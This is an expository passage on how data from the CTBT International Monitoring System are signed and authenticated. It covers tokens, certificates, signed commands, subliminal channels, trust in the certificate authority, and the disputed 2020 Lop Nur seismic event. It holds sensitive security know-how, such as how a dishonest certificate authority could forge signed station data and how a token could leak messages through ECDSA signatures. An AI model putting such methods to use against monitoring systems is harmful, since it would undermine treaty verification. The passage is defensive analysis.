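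Even well-run stations send some data late. Güralp's manual gives the example of an array with three sensor sites and a central computer that waits three seconds for all their data. If one site's link fails for five seconds, the computer sends a frame with the data from the other two, then sends the late subframe in a separate frame.

### Signing at the sensor or in the central building

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended authenticating data "at the station", which can mean at each sensor or at the building that collects the data. In an array, the two may be kilometres apart. The signature protects data only once the token has signed them, so if the token is in the building, the signature doesn't protect the data on the way there.

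If every digitiser has its own token, the data are signed before they leave the sensor site. Nanometrics' Europa digitisers work this way, with the token on a card inside the instrument. The computer in the central building can add a second signature to the complete frame with its own token. This protects the way the frame was put together, including its sequence number.

The alternative is to have a token only in the central building, which means fewer tokens to buy and fewer certificates to renew. But anyone with access to the cable or radio link from the sensor, or to the software on the central computer, could change the samples before the token signed them. The signature would still be valid, so no recipient could tell from it that the samples had been changed.

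The IMS has equipment for both arrangements. The secretariat developed the Standard Station Interface (SSI), station software that collects data from the digitisers, signs them using a token, stores them and sends them on. Moumouni Kountche, Marty and Doury, in *SSI new Configurator*, report that more than 150 IMS stations use it. SSI can also take in data already in the CD1.1 format. The CTBTO's 2026 course covered certificates for SSI and for digitisers made by Güralp, Nanometrics and Kinemetrics. How much of the path from the sensor a signature protects therefore depends on how the particular station is set up.

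### Signed e-mail from radionuclide stations

Radionuclide stations produce samples at intervals and send their results by e-mail. They sign these messages using S/MIME (Secure/Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions), a standard that ordinary e-mail software also supports. S/MIME attaches the signature and the sender's certificate to the message.

Sandia tested data signing for radionuclide stations in 1999, after earlier demonstrations at seismic and infrasound stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes the test, which used an automatic air sampler and analyser developed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another American government laboratory. The team modified the sampler to sign its messages with a FORTEZZA card, a type of signing token, then sent signed messages to a data centre and verified them there. They also authenticated the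 data centre's commands and the sampler's responses, and used a command to change the sampler's keys and retrieve the new public key.

The team concluded that the IMS could apply the method to its radionuclide stations immediately. The demonstration is evidence that the method works, but the system's builders ran the test themselves, and the published summary does not mention any attempt to defeat the system.

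Sending the certificate with the message is convenient, but the recipient must still check that the secretariat's certificate authority issued it and has not withdrawn it. Otherwise a forger could attach a certificate of their own. A failed check is also more serious than at a seismic station, because one message may contain the result of a whole day's sampling.

Signed e-mail also carries requests for data. The International Data Centre (IDC)'s *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000) includes rules for authenticating messages and an example of a signed request. The IDC's format also defined a status report on authentication, but the IDC did not support it in 2000. In the Nanometrics system, the program that answers data requests looks for a valid certificate in any signed message it receives and includes one in the signed messages it sends.

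### Signed commands from Vienna

Staff in Vienna sometimes need to operate a station's equipment remotely. They may order a calibration, in which the equipment feeds a known signal into a sensor to check its response. At a radionuclide station, they may request a measurement of the detector's background or of a blank filter. They also send commands to manage the station's keys. An outsider who could send such commands might disturb the record at a chosen moment or stop the station from signing.

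The secretariat must authorise these core commands, and each carries a signature that meets the same requirements as those on data. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the station must authenticate every remote command, including those in a remote login session. The sender in Vienna therefore signs commands and the equipment at the station checks them, which is the reverse of the arrangement for data.

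The signature shows who sent a command, but the station must also check that the sender is permitted to give it. In the Nanometrics system, the token in the station's computer stores a list of users and their permissions for this check.

Changing a key remotely takes two commands, so that data keep flowing during the change. The first, GENERATE_KEYPAIR, makes the token create a new pair of keys in an unused slot. The equipment returns a certificate request, and the station continues signing with the old key. After the authority has issued the certificate and recipients have installed it, the second command, START_KEYPAIR, switches the station to the new key. If somebody sends START_KEYPAIR when the slot is empty, signing fails and the data stop.

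These rules apply to remote commands, but operators at the station can also manage a token directly. With Güralp's equipment, they can erase all the keys on the card and start again. Güralp's script for this sets the card's PIN to 1234 unless the operator chooses another. Erasing the card would interrupt the data and require a new certificate, so recipients would notice, but they would not know from the interruption alone why it had happened.

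### Algorithms and tokens in use

The secretariat adopted the American Digital Signature Standard for the IMS in 1999. The standard originally used an older signature procedure, DSA, with keys of up to 1,024 bits, and the hash procedure SHA-1. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and Miljanovic and colleagues report that 1,024-bit keys no longer gave an adequate margin of safety either.

The known attacks on SHA-1 let an attacker construct two new sets of data with the same hash, but they do not provide a practical way to match the hash of a frame that a station has already signed. An attacker who worked out a station's private key from its public key, however, could sign any data in the station's name.

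The secretariat proposed to Working Group B that the network move to ECDSA in stages. The existing tokens could support it after a software update. By 2018, the secretariat had added ECDSA to SSI and tested it successfully at several stations, including infrasound stations in Brazil and Paraguay and a primary seismic station in Ukraine. Sandia had listed ECDSA as the standard in 2014, probably before many stations were using it. Miljanovic and colleagues do not say how many stations had switched by 2019, and some may still have been using DSA.

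The tokens have also needed replacing. For years the secretariat preferred the LYNKS card, made by the American company SPYRUS. In August 2017 SPYRUS announced that it would stop making these cards, which cost more than 1,000 euros each. The secretariat therefore added support for the SmartCard-HSM, which cost 56 euros, and tested it in 2018 at the German seismic station at Freyung. In 2019 SSI supported both types.

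The secretariat was also working to automate more of the handling of keys, certificates and revocation lists. A later version of the software, described by Moumouni Kountche and colleagues, guides operators through setting up signing. It retrieves the station's certificate from the secretariat and updates the revocation lists automatically. Operators on the 2026 course were still to learn how to generate the keys and request the certificates themselves, according to CTBTO's announcement, which does not name the algorithms or tokens.

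## Who has to trust the keys

A valid signature shows which key signed the data, but a recipient relies on the secretariat's register to learn which station holds it. A state under suspicion may not see the secretariat as neutral. Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a more general form of this problem before the treaty existed.

### Two parties who might both cheat

In Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), a "monitor" collects data on the territory of a "host", and each assumes the other will cheat. The host might alter the data to hide a violation, and the monitor might invent data showing one that never happened. The system also has to convince other states, because they must be able to judge between the two.

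Suppose the monitor publishes seismic data that look like an explosion, and the host replies that the monitor made them up. Whether anyone else can settle the dispute depends on the kind of key that protects the data.

A *shared secret key* is a number held by both the station's equipment and the monitor. The equipment calculates a short tag from the key and the data, and the monitor repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. Mukhortova, in a CTBTO conference poster on data from on-site inspections, describes a standard method called HMAC:

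HMAC(K, M) = H((K ⊕ opad) || H((K ⊕ ipad) || M))

K is the key, M is the message, H is a hash function, and "opad" and "ipad" are fixed patterns of digits. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings digit by digit, and || joins them end to end.

The monitor needs K to check a tag, but anyone who has K can also calculate a valid tag for any message. A valid tag convinces only the monitor, which knows that it did not make the tag itself. As far as anyone else can tell, the tag on the disputed ten seconds could have come from either the station or the monitor. Giving other states the key would let them check the tag, but each of them could then forge one too.

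A shared key can be enough if only the inspectorate has to trust the data. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) describes an electronic seal for containers of nuclear material whose first version used shared keys. Shared-key calculations take little power, so the seal's battery can last for years. The seal's simple electronics are also easier for an inspectorate to check for hidden features.

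Digital signatures prevent the monitor from forging the station's data, because the monitor needs only the public key to check a signature. Any state could use the same key to make that check. In the dispute over the ten seconds, a valid signature would mean that either the station's token had signed the data or somebody else had obtained its private key.

Everyone who checks the data must have the right public key. Coram and colleagues describe a seal that sends its public key over the facility operator's own network, where the operator could intercept the key and replace it with one of its own. The operator could then change each message and sign it again with its own key, and every check would succeed. They propose that a signing authority controlled by the inspectorate sign the seal's public key in a secure place before the seal goes into use.

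The secretariat's certificate authority does the same job for the IMS. But in Coram and colleagues' example, the inspectorate controls the authority and is the only user of the data, whereas the IMS has many users, none of whom controls the authority alone.

### Messages hidden in signatures

A host may also worry that foreign equipment on its territory will send out more information than the host agreed to. The host can inspect data sent in readable form, but the signature sent with them looks like a random number.

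Simmons (1998) traces this concern to a 1978 American plan in *The history of subliminal channels*. The plan was meant to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles the United States had placed in a field of 1,000 silos, without learning which silos held them. The verification messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden messages. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a very short hidden message could have revealed a missile's position. The United States never used the scheme. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than to the hidden channel.

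The signatures at IMS stations could carry hidden messages too. A dishonest manufacturer could build a token that uses a message, instead of a random number, as the k in each ECDSA signature. Anyone who knows the private key d can then recover the message:

k = s⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

In the earlier small example, this is the remainder after dividing 803, or 11 × (10 + 9 × 7), by 19. The remainder is 5, the value of k that the token used. With 256-bit numbers, each signature could hide nearly 32 bytes.

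A manufacturer who did not know d could still use a slower method. The token would try different values of k until the last eight bits of r matched the next eight bits of the message, which would take about 256 attempts per signature on average. At 25,920 signatures a day, a three-channel station could send out about 26 kilobytes daily. If the token also encrypted the message, the signatures would still look random. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* showed that detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

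A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would prevent this, because the token could not select among many, as it can with ECDSA.

Spying is probably a modest risk at a seismic station, because the token handles measurements the host has already agreed to share. To reveal much else, it would need another source of information, such as a hidden microphone. A manufacturer who knew the private key could do more harm by forging the station's data. A Russian operator using the American cards that the secretariat long preferred would therefore have had to trust the manufacturer or find a way to examine the cards.

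### Simmons's solution

Simmons's 1988 solution was to join two or more private authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. With digital signatures, it could work as follows:

1. The sensor's data go to a device supplied by the host, which signs them.
2. The data and the host's signature go to a device supplied by the monitor, which signs both.
3. A third state that trusts neither party adds a device of its own.
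4. Recipients accept the data only if all the signatures are valid.

Simmons claimed four properties for the joined system:

- No part of the data has to be secret from any participant at any time. The host can read everything before it leaves the country.
- No party can make an undetectable forgery, and no group can do so unless it includes every party. If the host and the monitor conspired, they would still lack the third state's key.
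- No party can reduce the others' confidence in the data by acting alone. A host might publish its own private key and then claim that anybody could have signed an incriminating record, but the other signatures would remain good evidence.
- An arbiter can be persuaded by logical argument that the data are authentic.

Simmons assumed that a suitable system for collecting the data already existed and that cheating could only mean manipulating the data, for example by forging, changing or resending them. If a host had tampered with the sensor, all three devices would sign the same false reading. His claim to have a "complete technical solution" to trustworthy verification is too broad, because his solution protects data only after a sound sensor has produced them.

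### Spreading control of the register

The IMS depends on a central register instead of a chain of devices from rival parties. When a station signs its data twice, the same operator manages both tokens, so the second signature doesn't give another state any control.

While the network was still being planned, Draelos, at Sandia, warned in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) that a failure of the IDC in Vienna could disable the whole system. He recommended distributing trust in key management among several parties, having two people take part in producing event bulletins, and using the NDCs as a backup for storing and routing data.

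Draelos also found no agreement on which threats the system faced or whom it should trust. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996), another Sandia report, found no clear consensus on the security requirements. The following year, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* set out requirements for managing the keys and proposed a complete system to meet them. The proposed system used public keys and distributed trust in ways similar to commercial systems.

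Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes what an unnamed environmental monitoring body did in practice. The body was very probably the CTBTO, because its sensors covered the air, the oceans and the solid earth, and its data format reserved 40 bytes for a signature. Crawford had also been head of information security at the IDC, according to RSA Conference's *Scott Crawford*.

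The designers first considered *threshold cryptography*, which divides a private key among n people so that any m of them can use it together but a smaller group cannot. They rejected it because researchers had found ways for a few participants to forge signatures in some of these systems, and because no practical version existed for the Digital Signature Standard. Several governments preferred that standard because its keys were meant only for signing. The main alternative, RSA, could also encrypt, and governments were worried about exporting encryption technology.

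The organisation chose an administrative rule instead:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair. If satisfied with the process, its members send the public key to the key management centre in messages bearing their own signatures.
2. A group of registration officers at the centre checks the signatures and the evidence that the team was at the station.
3. If at least m of the n officers approve, the authority issues the certificate.

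With the team watching, a host could not easily generate the keys outside the token. The procedure also helped with some sensors that could not produce a standard certificate request, which is signed with the new private key to prove that the requester holds it. For these sensors, the team's observations replaced that proof.

An administrative rule is weaker than threshold cryptography in one respect. The authority still has a single private key, so anyone who gains control of that key can sign a certificate without the officers' approval.

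Multiple approvals can also give false confidence. Five people who each miss an error one time in ten should all miss it only one time in 100,000 if they check independently. But Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a case from 2007 in which several successive checks failed and the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana. Some staff had skipped their checks and others had done them badly, which Anderson attributes to people relying on one another and becoming careless.

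In the early 2000s, when Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the sites were sending signed data. Users who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but disliked the burden of its procedures. Those who understood it less well tended to think the burden outweighed the benefits. The secretariat may have changed the approval procedure since then.

### Equal access as a check on Vienna

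States can also use their equal access to the data to check the secretariat. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* cites IMS data as an example of information that an international organisation shares with its member states. Authorised users can request station data and the IDC's products through the CTBTO's web portal.

If the IDC left an event out of its bulletin to protect a powerful state, an NDC with the raw data could find the event and show other governments the signed records. Draelos wrote in 1996 that NDCs can also produce event bulletins, as long as the data keep their integrity. NDCs can keep their own records of failed signatures too, which Crawford and Chadwick saw as a way to keep anyone from hiding the failures.

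Equal access gives less protection against a false register, because if every NDC takes its certificates from the secretariat's directory, they could all accept the same false key. An NDC that keeps old certificates and compares them with new ones is more likely to notice.

### A dishonest certificate authority

Suppose somebody who controls the certificate authority wants to make it look as if a state tested a nuclear weapon. They cannot work out the station's private key, so they generate a new key pair, certify the public key in the station's name and sign invented data with the new private key. If they can also get that data to the NDCs, every signature check will succeed.

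The host could expose the forgery, because it should still have the original ten seconds of data in storage, signed with the key that everyone accepted on Monday. The authority might reply that the station had changed its token. An inspection team could then have the token sign a fresh random number to show which key it currently held. The messages that the original team signed when it registered the station would show which key the station started with. Those messages would be much better evidence if several states had kept copies from that time.

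The invented explosion would also be missing from other stations' records. To add it to those records, the forger would need false keys for several stations, and each station's host could produce its own originals.

The table compares this forgery with other ways to misuse the authority.

| Misuse | Effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key and sign invented data with it | The invented data pass the check | The host, and any NDC that kept the old certificate |
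| Revoke a valid certificate | The IDC stops using the station's data to detect events | The host, and anyone who reads the revocation list |
| Delay the certificate for a new key | Recipients cannot verify the station's new data | The host, but the delay may look like an ordinary administrative problem |
| Certify an impostor as a sender of commands | The station may obey false commands | The station operator, if the commands affect the equipment |
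| Certify a key that the host holds outside the token | The host can change its data and sign them again | Nobody, from the signatures alone |

Revoking a certificate would not destroy the data. An NDC could keep using the old public key and decide for itself whether to believe the result. The authority also could not alter signed copies already stored in national archives.

An outsider who stole the authority's private key could do less than a dishonest official, because the key alone would not give access to the online directory. Radionuclide stations would be an easier target, because the thief could attach a false certificate to a signed e-mail, though recipients could detect it by comparing it with the directory. CTBTO's *Maturity Level Assessment of the PTS' IT Security Framework and Practices* (October 2025) invited bids for an assessment of the secretariat's IT security in general.

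A false certificate might not be enough to command a station if the station's token also checks the sender's permissions. Crawford and Chadwick also describe a plan to require more than one person to issue the same command, but the organisation had not yet implemented it.

The last case in the table is the most serious, because the host has no reason to complain. There is only one key, its certificate is valid, and the host's copies match the altered data in Vienna. Honest observers at the station could prevent this when the keys are generated. After that, other states would have to find evidence other than the signatures, such as a conflict with another station's record.

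Simmons's design would close this gap if a rival state had its own signing device at the station, but every extra device is another thing that can fail. Suppose each device works 99 per cent of the time, failures are independent, and the station stops sending when any device fails. With two devices, the station would send data 98.01 per cent of the time. With three, it would send data 97.03 per cent of the time, below the 98 per cent required of a primary seismic station.

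## What a valid signature leaves open

Even if the keys and the register are sound, a valid signature does not show that the sensor was measuring the ground properly. Somebody may have disconnected the sensor, let its calibration drift or given it a false input.

### Authenticating the equipment

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk 2015) distinguishes two meanings of "authentication". *Data authentication* shows that data came from the specified equipment during the right period and that nobody altered them afterwards. *Equipment authentication* gives confidence that the hardware and software report accurately on whatever they monitor. A signature provides data authentication, but it helps with equipment authentication only by protecting the station's reports on its own condition.

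Correctly signed data can still mislead inspectors. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) considers an unattended instrument that measures spent nuclear fuel using a radioactive source of known strength. If the source's strength differed from what the inspectors assumed, the instrument would record and sign its readings correctly, but the inspectors would draw the wrong conclusion. The data would be "bit-for-bit correct" and yet "utterly untrue". Analysts of seismic data also make assumptions, for example about the sensor's sensitivity and its contact with the ground.

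Baldwin sets five requirements for trusting an unattended instrument, and only one of them concerns signatures on its output. The table compares the requirements with the arrangements at IMS stations.

| Baldwin's requirement | Nearest counterpart in the IMS |
|---|---|
| Secure the instrument | Locked enclosures and intrusion switches |
| Sign all data that leave it | Signing tokens |
| Authenticate inputs where necessary | Signed commands from Vienna |
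| Control the instrument's surroundings | The site survey, then checks on background noise |
| Have independent experts try to defeat the whole system | In part, the review of the secretariat's IT security for which it invited bids in 2025 |

None of the prototype fuel instruments met any of the five when Baldwin wrote. Their developers had concentrated on making the measurement work.

### Locks, switches and visits

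According to Sandia National Laboratories, the equipment at an IMS station is kept in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch that is triggered when somebody opens the enclosure. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations report the state of the switch in their data streams, while radionuclide stations send a message when the state changes. The IDC monitors these reports.

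Operators have to open the enclosure for maintenance, so staff in Vienna need to check each report against the work they know about. The switch also detects only the intrusions its designers anticipated. Baldwin warns that most electronic tamper detection is only partly effective for this reason. He puts more emphasis on a *tamper-indicating enclosure*, a continuous surface around the instrument that shows lasting damage if anyone breaks through it.

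He prefers such an enclosure to cameras. Cameras rarely cover every surface, and people have to search long recordings for something that may have lasted seconds. Damage to an enclosure usually remains until an inspector arrives.

The enclosure is useful only if somebody inspects it. Suppose inspectors examine one on 1 March and again on 1 September. If they find it intact in September, they can trust the data from the past six months. If they find signs of a breach, Baldwin's rule is to trust none of the data since 1 March, even where the signatures are valid, because the intruder may have obtained the private key. For a seismic station with three channels, that would mean discarding about 4.8 million subframes.

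The rule is hard to apply to the IMS, because the protocol sets no minimum number of visits. Baldwin also assumes a single user of the data, who can inspect the instrument in person. An NDC in Tokyo has no right to inspect a station in Kazakhstan, so it relies on what the secretariat finds there.

An enclosure also cannot contain the rock or air that the sensor measures, and it does not show that the equipment inside had not been rigged before it arrived. Baldwin cites the accusation that Volkswagen's engines had a hidden switch to manipulate emissions tests. He therefore wants control of the supply chain as well as an independent attempt to defeat the instrument.

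Calibration tests the equipment more directly, and staff in Vienna can order it remotely. Baldwin regards the ability to call for a test signal at any moment as a distinct advantage in an unattended instrument, because it makes deliberate manipulation harder. But a calibration checks only the parts that the test signal passes through, and only at the time of the test.

### Comparing a station with the Earth

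Sandia calls the IMS arrangement a "two-factor approach". The first factor, which it calls data surety, covers signatures, station security and the control of commands. The second is geophysical analysis, in which analysts watch a station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

A seismometer always records some background noise, because ocean waves, wind and traffic shake the ground slightly. Each site has its own usual level. If a sensor lost half its sensitivity, the recorded background would fall by about 6 decibels (20 log₁₀ 2). Extra noise near the station would raise it. Analysts in Vienna could see either change if it were sudden, but not what caused it. A gradual change is harder to notice, because aging instruments and seasonal weather also shift the background slowly.

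Earthquakes allow a second comparison. Each station that records one gives its own estimate of the magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + Q(Δ, h)

A is the size of the ground motion and T is the period of the wave. Q is a standard correction for the earthquake's distance Δ and depth h. The magnitude in a bulletin is an average of such estimates.

A station with half its proper sensitivity would give magnitude estimates too low by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A single earthquake would not reveal this if estimates from properly working stations also varied by about 0.3. Over 100 earthquakes, the uncertainty in the station's average error would shrink to 0.3/√100, or 0.03, and the shift would be obvious. The IDC reports around 100 events a day (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009, *Putting the CTBT into practice*). A station that recorded ten of them a day would have enough data for this test in ten days.

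This check needs nothing from the host and works between visits. It is good at finding lasting changes, but two minutes of interference would barely affect a ten-day average, so analysts would need another station's record of the same two minutes to detect it.

### Waves that cross borders

An underground explosion sends waves in all directions, including across the host's borders. The host may be able to interfere with its own stations, but it has no control over its neighbours' stations.

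To locate an event, analysts estimate four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. Four arrival times from well-spread stations are just enough for this in principle, and each additional one is a check on the result, so 19 arrivals provide 15 checks. The seismologist Kitov explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) that the IDC allows an arrival in its reviewed bulletin to differ from the predicted time by up to two seconds. The fastest waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second over regional distances, so two seconds correspond to about 16 kilometres.

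A host that falsified its own record would therefore have to match the timing and strength of signals it did not control. If it made its stations look quiet, analysts could use records from other countries to calculate what those stations should have recorded. If it tried to make an explosion look like an earthquake somewhere else, the false arrival times would have to agree with genuine ones from several countries. The operator of an AI data center would not have this difficulty unless its computing produced a signal that outsiders could measure.

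Coxhead and Jepsen, writing for the verification organisation VERTIC, see the overlap between stations as reinforcing the signatures. They argue that if several stations detect an event, there should be no dispute that it happened, though there may be about what it means. The signatures also make it easier to investigate disagreements between stations. When one record conflicts with five others and all six have valid signatures, analysts can check the sensor and its surroundings before they suspect somebody of editing the data.

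Corroboration can work even for very small events. Two days after North Korea's nuclear test of 9 September 2016, a magnitude 2.1 seismic event occurred near the test site. The IDC's automatic processing missed it, but Kitov (2016), in *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation*, found it in the records of two IMS arrays outside North Korea's control, one in Russia and one in South Korea.

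The method is less dependable for radionuclide stations, because the wind may carry material past only one of them. On land, governments can also use data from stations outside the IMS. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), thousands of stations operate independently of both the IMS and the American government's monitoring network. But those two networks shared 22 seismic stations, so a signal that appears in both may have come from a single instrument.

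### How small an explosion the network can detect

Waves weaken as they spread, so a large explosion reaches stations around the world, while a small one may reach two, one or none. Robert Floyd said in a statement of 6 February 2026 that the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). That is half the one-kiloton figure from the negotiations and about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

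Other estimates are much lower. The National Research Council cites a 2002 assessment that the completed IMS could detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who thought explosions of a few tons might be detectable at known test sites, where analysts have records of earlier explosions for comparison.

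The figures differ partly because the threshold depends on how many stations are near the site, and partly because recording a signal is easier than identifying its source. The 2002 assessment found that confirming that an explosion of less than a few kilotons was nuclear might require an on-site inspection. Stations may therefore record an explosion below 500 tonnes, but analysts may not be able to tell what caused it.

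A tester can also weaken the signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a method called *decoupling*. The decoupling factor is the actual yield divided by the yield inferred from the seismic signal. Liang cites National Research Council figures in which the largest recorded factor is 70, in a salt dome, but the factor in rock would be only 20 to 40. A one-kiloton explosion in rock could then look like one of 25 to 50 tonnes, far below Floyd's threshold.

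Decoupling is difficult. In his 2026 paper Kitov estimates that decoupling a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities reached decoupling factors of only 5 to 10. Even if the seismometers missed a test, radioactive gas could escape through cracks in hard rock and expose it.

### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of a test of this kind. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such tests. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

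In his statement the same day, Floyd said that the IMS had detected no event at that time consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analyses since then had not changed this finding.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details on 17 February, describing a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. The record came from PS23, a primary seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" of anything except a single explosion. He ruled out an earthquake and thought the data did not fit mining blasts.

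In a second statement, from CTBTO (2026), Floyd confirmed that the network had detected something at 09:18. He described "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", both far below the 500-tonne level. He said it was not possible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. His two statements are compatible because the network can record a signal that analysts cannot match to an explosion. But someone who had read only the first could have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing.

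China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

### One faint record

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs Norway's stations, published its own analysis on 19 February. An explosion pushes outwards, so it tends to produce strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves that move the ground from side to side. The compressional waves from the 09:18 event were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion.

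NORSAR did not think this settled the matter. An earthquake sends out waves unevenly, so a station in one direction may record a pattern like an explosion's, while stations elsewhere would show the difference. With only one good station, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that the signal was weak and a natural event was still possible (Connecticut Public, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

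Dando estimated that if the event was a nuclear explosion, its magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton in a large cavity. The decoupling factors for rock give a similar range. An apparent yield of 10 tons would mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons, and an apparent 25 tons would mean 500 to 1,000 tons. The magnitude therefore fits the American account, but a small earthquake could have the same magnitude.

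The location is also uncertain. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, points out that the coordinates in Floyd's second statement are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are about 59 kilometres apart. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that an underground explosion can cause a second jolt when its cavity collapses. But both jolts would then come from the same place.

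These distances would count strongly against the American account if the coordinates were precise, but NORSAR warned that nobody could locate the signal precisely. With only one station, analysts have to estimate the direction the waves came from, and at 720 kilometres an error of ten degrees shifts the estimated location sideways by about 127 kilometres. The coordinates are therefore weak evidence for either side.

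The table compares the event with three others in this part of Asia. Magnitude is logarithmic, so an event of magnitude 4.8 produces roughly 100 times the ground motion of one of magnitude 2.75.

| Event | Magnitude | Records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near North Korea's test site, 11 September 2016 | 2.1 | Arrays in Russia and South Korea | Located near the earlier nuclear test |
| Lop Nur region, 22 June 2020, 09:18 UTC | 2.75 | PS23 in Kazakhstan is the only station publicly named | Cause unresolved |
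| North-western China, 22 June 2020, 10:38 UTC | 3.9 | 19 arrivals | Too strong to be the alleged test |
| Near Lop Nur, 27 February 2022 | 4.8 | Stations in central Asia, Alaska and elsewhere | More like earlier earthquakes than nuclear tests |

The last row comes from *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* by Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022). They could compare the event's waves with those of past earthquakes and tests in the region because many stations had recorded it clearly. Yeaw made a similar comparison for the 2020 event when he repeated the accusation in Geneva later in February, according to fnnews (2026). He had much less data to compare. The documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the weakest produced ground motion about 140 times as large as the 2020 event did.

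### A search for events the bulletin had missed

Kitov's 2026 paper reprocessed IMS data from the region for 21 to 23 June 2020. The IDC's ordinary detector looks for a sudden rise in the strength of the record, which a faint signal may not produce. Kitov used *waveform cross-correlation*, which searches instead for a familiar shape. A computer takes the record of a known event as a template, slides it along the new data and calculates their similarity at each point:

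C = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²)

The x values are samples from the template and the y values are samples from the new record. C is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, whatever their size, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Under ideal conditions, with artificial random noise, the method can find a signal about a tenth as large as the noise around it.

With 76 templates, Kitov's program found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The IDC's reviewed bulletin listed only one for the area, the magnitude 3.9 event at 10:38. Two-thirds of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov took this as a hint that most came from mining and other industry. He estimates that the bulletin is complete for the wider region only from about magnitude 4, so it means little that a magnitude 2.75 event is missing from it.

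The paper does not establish what happened at 09:18. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test only from the news and did not specifically examine that minute. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events. The templates came from events in the IDC's bulletin and very probably included no Chinese nuclear test, since China held its last acknowledged one in 1996. The method works best when the template and the new event come from nearly the same place, so it could have missed an explosion at a new site.

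Other kinds of evidence have not resolved the question either. Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examines satellite images of the site. According to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026), the study found nothing conclusive for or against the accusation, and a test could have taken place outside the area in the images. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German research institute SWP, also finds the seismic evidence inconclusive, but argues that Germany should take the possibility of a test seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

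An on-site inspection might have found radioactive gas or a cavity. But even if the treaty had been in force, the uncertain location would have been a problem. Coxhead and Jepsen give the maximum inspection area as 1,000 square kilometres. A square of that area is about 32 kilometres across, too small to include both places in Floyd's statement.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear explosion in a tunnel. Scientists can compare the signals with the explosion's known size and position. That may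 help them interpret faint records in future, but there will still be only one station's record of 22 June 2020.

### Nobody disputed the data

In their reported public statements, neither the two governments nor Floyd nor NORSAR questioned whether the record from PS23 was genuine. China accused the United States of inventing a pretext but did not claim anyone had forged or altered the data. The dispute was over how to interpret a faint signal and how much could be concluded from one station's data.

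There is little reason to credit the signatures with this. None of the reported statements mentions them, and the station was in Kazakhstan, a third country, so China had no chance to interfere with it. Yeaw and NORSAR could also agree that there was a signal because both had access to the data. NORSAR analyzed the data independently of the Americans but did not supply a second measurement.

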